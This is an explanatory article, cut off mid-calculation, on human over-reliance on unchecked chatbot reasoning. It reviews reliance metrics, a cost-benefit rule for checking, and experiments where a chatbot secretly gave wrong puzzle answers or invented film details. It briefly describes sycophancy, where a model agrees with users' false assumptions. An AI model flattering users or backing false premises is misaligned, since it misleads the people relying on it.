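# Over-reliance on AI reasoning that is not checked against evidence

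## What counts as over-reliance on AI reasoning

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's answers unchecked when checking them, or using what one already knew, would have been worth the effort. Researchers have studied related behaviour since the 1990s, at first among pilots and other operators who followed automated aids. Chatbots have changed the problem because they usually give reasons with their answers, and a reader who finds the reasons convincing may see no need to look for evidence. Accepting an answer this way is sometimes a mistake and sometimes as sensible as taking a doctor's word, so over-reliance cannot be measured just by counting how often people agree with a machine.

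### How a language model produces an argument

A chatbot runs on a language model, which uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, so that its predictions follow the patterns of that writing, including its arguments. They then train it further to favour answers that human raters prefer or that match known solutions. Many current models write a step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. Users may see all of it, a summary or none of it. Some models can also search the web or run code and add the results to the text.

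This procedure often produces good reasoning, but no step in it checks a premise against the world unless the model opens a source or runs a test. If a wrong fact enters the text early, later sentences tend to fit it because the model generates them from text that contains it. Training on human ratings can also cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If a user's question contains a false assumption, the model may repeat it and give reasons to support it.

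Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when the premises are also true. An argument can be fluent and valid and still have a false conclusion. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a jacket bought on 3 March can be returned on 28 March. The chatbot answers that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, that 30 days from 3 March is 2 April, and that the jacket can therefore be returned. The arithmetic is right and the conclusion follows, but the shop cut its return period to 14 days last year, so the return would be 11 days late. Going over the reasoning again would not reveal the error, but checking the shop's returns page would reveal it in under a minute.

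Reasoning is ungrounded when nobody has tested its premises or conclusion against data, sources or observation. It may still be correct. If the shop had kept its old rule, the same unchecked argument would have given the right answer.

### Kinds of check

A check is any step that could reveal an error, and different checks reveal different errors. Redoing the reasoning catches slips between the premises and the conclusion, such as a miscounted date. Opening a source catches a false or invented premise. Running a test checks the conclusion directly, as when a programmer runs the code or the owner of the jacket takes it to the till. In formal verification, which applies mainly to mathematics and software, someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies every step. A person can also rely on somebody else who has checked, such as a colleague or a journal's referee.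 This is the most common check, and it is only as good as the reasons for believing that the other person did the checking.

A check also has to be independent of the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that some participants did not fact-check at all and others did so by asking the same chatbot. Asking again can help, since a contradictory answer is a warning sign, but the model is likely to repeat a wrong fact it learned in training. Even participants who consulted other sources often stayed close to the chatbot's answer because they had seen it first.

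Checks also vary in difficulty. In many older settings, a person using a decision aid could not verify its recommendation at the moment of decision. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can often compare a claim with an outside source within seconds. Other tasks are slow to solve but quick to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a large maze, where finding the way out takes a long search but following a path someone has drawn is quick. They argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, as the drawn path does. Most explanations do not allow this. For example, an AI that wrongly labels a film review as positive can point to real words of praise in it, and a reader who looks only at those words will find the label credible. *Explanations are a Means to an End*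 (2025) disputes Fok and Weld's general rule, arguing that an explanation can also help by being statistically related to the right answer, even if it proves nothing.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is an attitude of expecting someone or something to help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of adopting the answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

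How much people say they trust or would rely on AI is only loosely related to how much they actually rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated readiness to rely on an AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less readiness to rely on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report more. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. *Verification Without Distrust* raises the possibility that people check chatbots routinely, whether or not they trust them. Surveys of trust in chatbots are therefore weak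 evidence of how people use them.

Counting accepted answers has a different weakness, because it doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Imagine that an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and that two people each accept 90 of them. One rejects ten wrong answers. The other rejects ten at random, eight right and two wrong. Their acceptance rates are the same, but the first person has better discrimination.

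Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of this. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first and received correct advice switched to the correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was right at first and received wrong advice kept their answer. Someone who always told correct advice from wrong advice would score 1 on both. Without the unaided first answer, a researcher cannot tell a person whom the AI misled from one who would have made the same error alone. Under an older convention, used in 10 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, both people count as over-reliant.

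In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, they switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 39% and 69%. Only the rise in switching was statistically significant, and only barely. If the highlights had simply made people more compliant, resistance to wrong advice should have fallen too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no such selectivity. Explanations in ordinary language raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on agreement with the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than wrong, more compliance alone will raise such a score.

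Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two failings mathematically. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the AI and the person's own first answer differ:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They compare γ with that of an ideal decision-maker who, in each disagreement, picks the answer with the better expected result given all the information shown. A person whose γ is higher than the ideal over-relies. To measure the loss, they calculate three scores: R for the ideal decision-maker, B for the real person, and Rᵐ for the best result anyone could reach while accepting the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did. R − Rᵐ is the loss from relying too much or too little, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases.

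When Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, they found that participants accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. This excess lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good. The main calculation overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do, because it in effect assumes knowledge of how each question turned out, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

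### When skipping a check is a mistake

Let p be the chance that the AI's answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of checking, and d the chance that the check catches and corrects an error if there is one. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked can expect to lose (1 − p)·L. Someone who checks pays c for certain, and suffers the loss only when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, for a total of c + (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Checking pays when

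(1 − p)·d·L > c

Suppose a check costs $5, in time or money, and catches errors with probability 0.8, and a wrong answer would cost $100. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4, so a sensible person skips it. If the AI is right half the time, the check is worth $40. The check is worth more than it costs whenever the AI is right less than 93.75% of the time.

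| Chance the AI is right (p) | Chance the check works (d) | Loss if wrong (L) | Value of the check | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | $100 | $4 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $100 | $40 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | $1,000 | $40 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $100 | $5 | Break-even |

The last row shows the effect of a poor check. Someone who doubts an answer that has a 50% chance of being right may gain almost nothing by asking the same chatbot again.

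The relevant p is the chance that the AI answers this kind of question correctly, which may be far from the model's average. People rarely know p, so they act on an estimate. Fok and Weld draw a distinction that matters for every experiment on the subject. Outcome-graded reliance counts a decision to rely on the AI as wrong whenever the AI turns out to be wrong, while strategy-graded reliance counts it as wrong only if the person should have expected to do better without the AI. In their example, a human is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for an uncertain person to defer to this AI, but outcome grading marks that decision as inappropriate on the rare occasions when the AI errs. The strategy standard is fairer but harder to apply, since it depends on what the person had reason to expect. Under this standard, someone who puts p at 0.95 merely because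 the prose is confident has still made a mistake, in estimating p rather than in acting on the estimate.

The rule treats each answer in isolation, but checking also teaches users how accurate the AI is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a population of users who choose between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it. In the model, users learn the AI's true accuracy only when they verify, and those who stop checking come to overestimate it. A check can therefore be worthwhile over the next hundred answers even if it takes more effort than it saves on the current one.

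Too much checking is also an error. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested how AI models rely on others, using 74 scenarios where the models could pay to test an imperfect collaborator before acting. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In one case the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. Among lawyers, the worry is that checking cancels out the gain from using AI. University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) hypothesizes that every increase in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater cost of verification.

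*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people respond to these costs and benefits, and that over-reliance is not a fixed weakness of human thinking. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. The researchers measured over-reliance by outcome, as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

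Without explanations, participants accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no measurable difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the hardest ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right, up") gave the same information as highlighting it but took more effort to follow, and it did no better than giving no explanation. When a change of colour marked the point where the AI's path went through a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. As expected, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

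These results fit the formula well, since the highlighted path lowered c and the bonus raised L. But they come from a favourable case, because whenever the AI was wrong, its path visibly crossed a wall, and anyone who followed it to the end would find the error. A false premise in a chatbot's argument usually has no such visible sign. People can also respond to changes in c and L in the right direction and still check too little or too much.

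### Deferring to reasons one cannot check

For much of what people believe, c is so high that checking is impractical. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, started from this point to defend deference. He was a philosopher who had struggled with first-year calculus, and he believed that relativity physics is correct but doubted that he could ever grasp the evidence for it. He held that such a belief can still be rational. He argued that if person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe it, then B also has a good reason to believe it, even if B could not understand A's evidence.

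Hardwig argued that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would be worse off, with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. He concluded that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. This applies to scientists too. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Its data took about 50 person-years to collect, and no author could have produced the paper alone. Many of them would not have known how a given number in it was obtained.

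The argument requires B to have good reasons to believe that A has carried out the inquiry that the claim requires. Hardwig grants that rational deference becomes impossible if B cannot find out who the experts are. If the best experts disagree, B should suspend judgement where possible. B may also refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is biased or acting in bad faith. A chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

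A listener who believes something on a speaker's word alone depends on the reliability and sincerity of a person who may be a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the Vulnerability problem. Hardwig claimed that an expert's good reasons give a layperson a reason to believe something without giving them evidence for it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that claim but keeps Hardwig's main point that people depend on experts and on one another, which makes the position less paradoxical. If an expert's word is evidence, it can be strong or weak, and the listener needs some idea of which.

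Hardwig's conditions distinguish justified from unjustified reliance on a chatbot fairly well. A model that has opened the shop's returns page and links to it has done the relevant inquiry, and the user can see that it has. If the model produced the 30-day rule from general patterns in its training text, neither it nor anyone else the user is relying on has done that inquiry for this particular shop. Past performance can also justify reliance, without any inquiry. People rightly accept a calculator's output because calculators have a long record of being right. But a language model's accuracy varies from subject to subject, so a good record in one is little evidence of accuracy in another.

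### What a study must supply

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other information contradicts it. Cognitive surrender, a newer term from the researchers Shaw and Nave, means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Both terms imply that the person made a mistake in relying on the system, so a study can't establish over-reliance just by showing that people agreed with a wrong answer.

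- The AI's true accuracy on the questions that participants saw. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate in general, but they chose the hotel reviews so that it was right on exactly half. A rate of agreement means little without such a figure. For this reason *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplies how often people follow a confident-sounding answer by how often such answers are wrong. The product was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both models from 2024.
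- What participants believed about that accuracy, and why. People who meet a chatbot in an experiment bring expectations from chatbots they have used before. If those expectations are reasonable and the experimenter has secretly made the AI worse, participants who follow it have been deceived more than they have been careless.
- How accurate participants were without the AI. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the AI outperformed the humans so consistently that always following it came close to the best possible strategy. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment the reverse held. Participants alone were right about 55% of the time on reviews where the AI was right 50% of the time, so their reluctance to follow it, which the measure records as under-reliance, cost them little.
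- A check that participants could have made, with some idea of its cost and of what was at stake. If they had no source to open and no way to work out the answer, they could only guess or defer. Stakes in experiments are usually low. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, many of them crowd workers on tasks outside their own expertise.
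- A comparison with advice from a person. The other four items can show that people relied too much, but they cannot show that AI had anything to do with it, since people also accept bad advice from one another.

Past findings on that last comparison are mixed. Some show algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. Others show algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than the human alternative. An experimenter who tests only AI advice cannot tell whether participants would have given the same advice more, less or equal weight if it had come from a stranger.

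## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

When people asked a chatbot for help with a short logic puzzle and it gave them a wrong answer, most of them adopted it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found this in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and called it cognitive surrender. The experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

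### The puzzles and the chatbot

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question their first thought. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) gives the best-known example. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat's price is $1.00 higher than the ball's, and the puzzle is to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

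Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles of this kind, reworded because many people know the originals. An answer is easy to check, since adding up two prices takes only a few seconds and needs no outside source.

Participants typed in their answers and could use or ignore a chat window that came with each puzzle. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and people could ask it about anything. If they asked about the puzzle, it gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants did not know that the researchers had instructed it which answer to give.

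In Study 1, 121 people worked without AI in a university laboratory and 238 had the chat window. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the window solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These rates cover every puzzle, including the nearly half on which the participant never opened the chat. When participants opened it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

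Participants also rated their overall confidence in their answers, which averaged 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it. People who had received more wrong answers were not measurably less confident. In Study 3, where participants rated each answer separately, they were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

### Time limits, pay and feedback

In Study 2, 228 of 485 participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. Everyone had the chat window on every puzzle but one, which served as a comparison. On that puzzle, accuracy was 46.9% without a time limit and 32.6% with one.

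The researchers expected people under a time limit to rely on the chatbot more, but these people opened it about as often as those without the limit. Once they opened it, they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers and 67.4% of its right ones, which suggests that they could not tell the two apart. People without the limit followed 74.6% of wrong answers and 80.3% of right ones. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant, however, and the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. When the chatbot was right, using it more than made up for the lost time. Among people under the time limit who used it at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

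Study 3 had 450 online participants. The researchers paid 238 of them 20 cents for each correct answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who opened the chat, this raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. Acceptance of right answers also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so people were better at telling good answers from bad, not just more suspicious. Wrong answers still lowered performance, as the paid group solved 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle without it.

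Study 3 gave the same people both pay and feedback, so it does not show which of the two mattered. Pay makes an error more costly, while feedback shows people how often the chatbot errs. If we ignore the lottery and count only the 20 cents at stake, a check that always works is worth one cent to someone who thinks the chatbot is right 95% of the time, and ten cents to someone who knows it is right half the time.

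Later experiments suggest that feedback and money can both affect how much people rely on AI advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first experiment, where everyone received this feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded people on the fifth question 95% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong did so 61% of the time. Without feedback, people did not learn to rely more on the accurate adviser than on the inaccurate one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*,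 found that monetary rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made people follow AI advice less.

### Who followed wrong answers

Shaw and Nave measured participants' trust in AI, their enjoyment of effortful thinking (known as need for cognition) and, with a two-minute test, their fluid intelligence. They pooled the three studies and looked at cases where someone had opened the chat and received a wrong answer. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 4.4 times the odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. The same increase in need for cognition divided those odds by about 2.2, and in fluid intelligence by about 2.7.

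Trust showed the most consistent result. In Study 2, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people who opened the chat followed its advice. People who used the chat at least twice scored no lower on the fluid intelligence test than people who used it once or never, but they trusted AI more. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so while trust may have influenced how they used the chatbot, their experience with it may also have influenced their trust.

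One possible explanation for the protective effect of intelligence is that people who can solve a puzzle easily will see that the chatbot's answer is wrong. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes a long-standing criticism that scores on these puzzles partly measure skill with numbers and not just the habit of reflecting. People who can't solve a puzzle may be just as willing to think but have no better answer.

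### What the 80% figure means

Press coverage of Study 1 centred on how often people followed wrong answers. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That figure excludes puzzles on which people didn't open the chat. Participants opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they took a wrong answer from it on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). People probably asked more often when they were unsure and therefore easier to persuade.

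The figure also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, who reported that almost everyone they asked about the bat-and-ball problem was at first inclined to answer "10 cents". In an interview in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw said that people without AI generally give either the tempting answer or the correct one. Since people without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong in Study 1, many who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have given it anyway. Shaw and Nave did not collect an answer before the advice, so they could not identify these people.

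The group without AI does allow an estimate of the average harm. Over all puzzles, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%. If it affected only the people who opened the chat, the whole fall came from 52.8% of the attempts:

(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.528 = 14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

If people open the chat on 100 puzzles and receive a wrong answer each time, they will copy it on about 80, but only about 27 more puzzles will end up wrong than if they had worked alone. The published standard errors give a range of roughly 18 to 36 puzzles, but the true range is somewhat wider because each person contributed several answers. The estimate depends on the assumption that the chatbot affected only people who opened it. This is plausible because, in Study 2, people who used it at most once did about as well as people did on the puzzle without AI.

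The same calculation for right answers gives a gain of about 46 points (25.2 ÷ 0.544). Right answers raised accuracy more than wrong answers lowered it, partly because many people would have given the wrong answer anyway. As a result, a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not make people less accurate overall.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with the chat available |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
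| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The last column combines puzzles where the chatbot was right with puzzles where it was wrong. In four of the five groups, people did slightly better with the unreliable chatbot than without it. But in Study 1, confidence rose by 11.7 points while overall accuracy rose by about 5, so people were more overconfident with the chatbot.

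Shaw and Nave measure cognitive surrender by the gap in accuracy between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. In Study 1 this gap was 39.5 points, but 25.2 of those points were improvement over having no AI. Even a careful person can produce a gap. Someone who can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle but cannot work one out will accept the chatbot's answer when it is 5 cents, which is correct, and reject it when it is 10 cents, but will then still have no answer. A fall in accuracy below the unaided level when the chatbot is wrong is much better evidence of over-reliance. Nave called that fall the key finding in an interview with The Capitol Forum, and said that a gain from right answers is to be expected whatever people do.

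### System 3 and automation bias

Psychologists often distinguish System 1, fast and intuitive thinking, from System 2, slow and deliberate thinking. Daniel Kahneman made the distinction famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning done by a machine. They argue that older theories treat all thinking as happening inside one person's head, so they don't explain how people decide whether to delegate to an AI, trust it or overrule it.

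Their theory distinguishes cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading. A person who offloads gives the AI a particular job and keeps reasoning about the result, while a person who surrenders adopts the AI's answer as their own after barely thinking about the question. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave's example of offloading is a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the human stays in charge of the reasoning. Other researchers also use the distinction, including in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human.

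Shaw and Nave classified people by their answers, not by how they thought. When someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, they counted adopting its answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Of these cases, 73.2% were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer and gave a different wrong one. But a person who thinks hard, arrives at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then gets the same answer from the chatbot counts as having surrendered. A person who ignores the chatbot and works out the correct answer of 5 cents alone counts as having offloaded, although they delegated nothing.

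Much of this also fits automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on this bias, which distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the aid did not flag. Copying "10 cents" from a chatbot is an error of commission. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) notes that automation bias also leads people to verify less, which would produce the fall in accuracy that Shaw and Nave observed.

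Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias concerns particular errors, whereas surrender is a general disposition to depend on the AI, in which people stop deliberating altogether. That could be true, and chatbots do differ from earlier aids in giving fluent reasons on almost any subject. But the experiments used one kind of puzzle in a single session, which the researchers list as limitations, and that is not enough to show a general disposition. Showing that people had stopped deliberating would also require some record of what they did before they asked the chatbot. People may simply have taken advice from a source they believed to be reliable because that was easier than working out the answer, which would also explain the results. The experiments are good evidence that people relied too much on the chatbot when checking was easy, but they do not establish a third system of thought.

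### Whether following the chatbot was reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. Nave told The Capitol Forum that surrendering makes sense if the AI is right, which it often is. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw said a next step for research is to ask when it is good to outsource thought. Wharton Executive Education suggests that deferring may be entirely rational in structured, well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Short arithmetic puzzles are structured and well defined, so outside the laboratory they are among the tasks where deference is easiest to defend.

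The chatbot was wrong half the time only because of its hidden instructions, so participants who knew ChatGPT from ordinary use could reasonably have expected it to do much better. The experiments did not directly measure how accurate people believed it to be on these puzzles, so they cannot show whether people followed its wrong answers out of carelessness or because they reasonably trusted it. Feedback in Study 3 partly removed this problem by showing participants when an answer they had taken from the chatbot was wrong. They still followed more than half of its wrong answers, although this includes answers from the first few puzzles, before they had learned much about how reliable it was.

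Jones and colleagues recorded participants' answers before the adviser responded, but their results show that over-reliance is still hard to judge. In their first experiment, the adviser always argued against the participant's initial answer on the final question. Participants whose initial answer was correct abandoned it 96% of the time if the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions, and 71% of the time if it had been right on half. These high rates are not clear evidence of over-reliance, because the researchers had deliberately picked a final question on which the participant was unsure, and average confidence on it was only 21%. For someone who is nearly guessing, trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. Participants in this experiment could not look anything up, and the conversations lowered their overall accuracy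 on the final question only from 51% to 47%.

Shaw and Nave's experiments do not show whether people would have followed a person less readily than the chatbot, because no group received the same answers from a human adviser. When The Capitol Forum's interviewer asked about this, Nave and Shaw replied that AI is always available, takes little effort to use and covers far more subjects than any one expert. Those are good reasons to expect people to consult AI more often, but they do not show that people scrutinise its answers less. Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers directly in their fourth experiment, and participants relied on the AI advisers 83% of the time and on the human ones 65% of the time. However, the human advisers were other participants, so people may have relied on the AI more partly because it argued better.

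## Film questions the chatbot could not answer

Most people can solve a short logic puzzle with enough effort, but they can't work out what car a film character drove by reasoning. If they don't remember, they can guess, look it up or say that they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues found that those with access to a chatbot's answers almost stopped saying "I don't know", although nearly all the chatbot's answers were wrong.

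### The questions and the advice

All participants answered the same six questions about details in films: the animal on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers chose small visual details because online text rarely mentions them, so a model trained mostly on text is likely to invent an answer. They used the model Step 3.5 Flash and never showed participants its name.

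In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the model and read its reply. About 10% of these requests failed, so the later studies showed participants one of three replies saved from Study 1a for each question, chosen at random. Monica drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but the three replies about her car named a 2007 Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a 1960 Fiat 600.

Participants could always decline to answer. Two of the researchers read every response and counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as declining. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

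### Fewer refusals and more errors

In Study 1a, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the chatbot declined 6%. In Study 1b, the figures were 44% and 3%. The later studies also recorded how many answers were correct. They added stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

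| Study | Participants | Stakes | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | None | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | None | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
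| 4 | | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 also asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it, a much larger difference than the 12 points Shaw and Nave found with their puzzles. People without AI declined less often in Study 2 than in the other studies, and the researchers suspected that the confidence question had encouraged them to guess. They left the question out of Studies 3 and 4.

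In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. People declined about as rarely as they did when they had to request the advice.

Participants with AI and no stakes did about as well as if they had copied every reply. Only two of the 18 saved replies were acceptable under the researchers' answer key, one describing a green turtle and the other a white uniform with blue trim. Someone who copied every reply would get about 11% right on average, and these participants got 10%, 11% and 7% right.

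### The effect of money

The researchers predicted that stakes would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. This interaction did not appear in any of the three studies that tested it. In Study 3, stakes raised declining by about 9 percentage points among people without AI and by about 6 among people with it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.51). In Study 4, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. The samples gave a 95% chance of detecting even a small interaction, so a large one is unlikely.

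People used the chatbot less when money was at stake. In Study 2 they asked for advice on 5.4 of the six questions without stakes and 4.9 with them, and in Study 3 on 5.3 and 4.5. They also answered more accurately. In Study 4, where everyone saw the advice, stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have disregarded what they read. Even then, people with AI got far fewer answers right than people without it.

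Adding stakes restored only a little of people's willingness to decline to answer. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the rate of declining rose from 3% to 8%, but this appears to combine two experiments. The 3% comes from Study 1b and the 8% from Study 3, where people with AI and no stakes declined 2% of the time.

This reluctance to decline was expensive, because the payment rule had no penalty for declining a question. In the stakes groups of Study 3, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about six cents per question.

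### Whether deferring was sensible

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in how often participants declined to answer "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". In Fok and Weld's terms, they are judging reliance by its outcome. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but the researchers did not tell participants so, and a sensible decision to delegate can still turn out badly.

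Experience with better chatbots could have led participants to expect good answers. In July 2026 the researchers put the same six questions to three stronger models. By their answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered five of the six acceptably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well; for example, it described the turtle's shell as purple. All three failed to identify Monica's car. Each model answered each question only once, so the results give only a rough idea of its accuracy, but they suggest that regular users of leading chatbots had little reason to expect an error rate near 90%.

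The payment rule makes it possible to say when answering was worthwhile. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected gain from giving it is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

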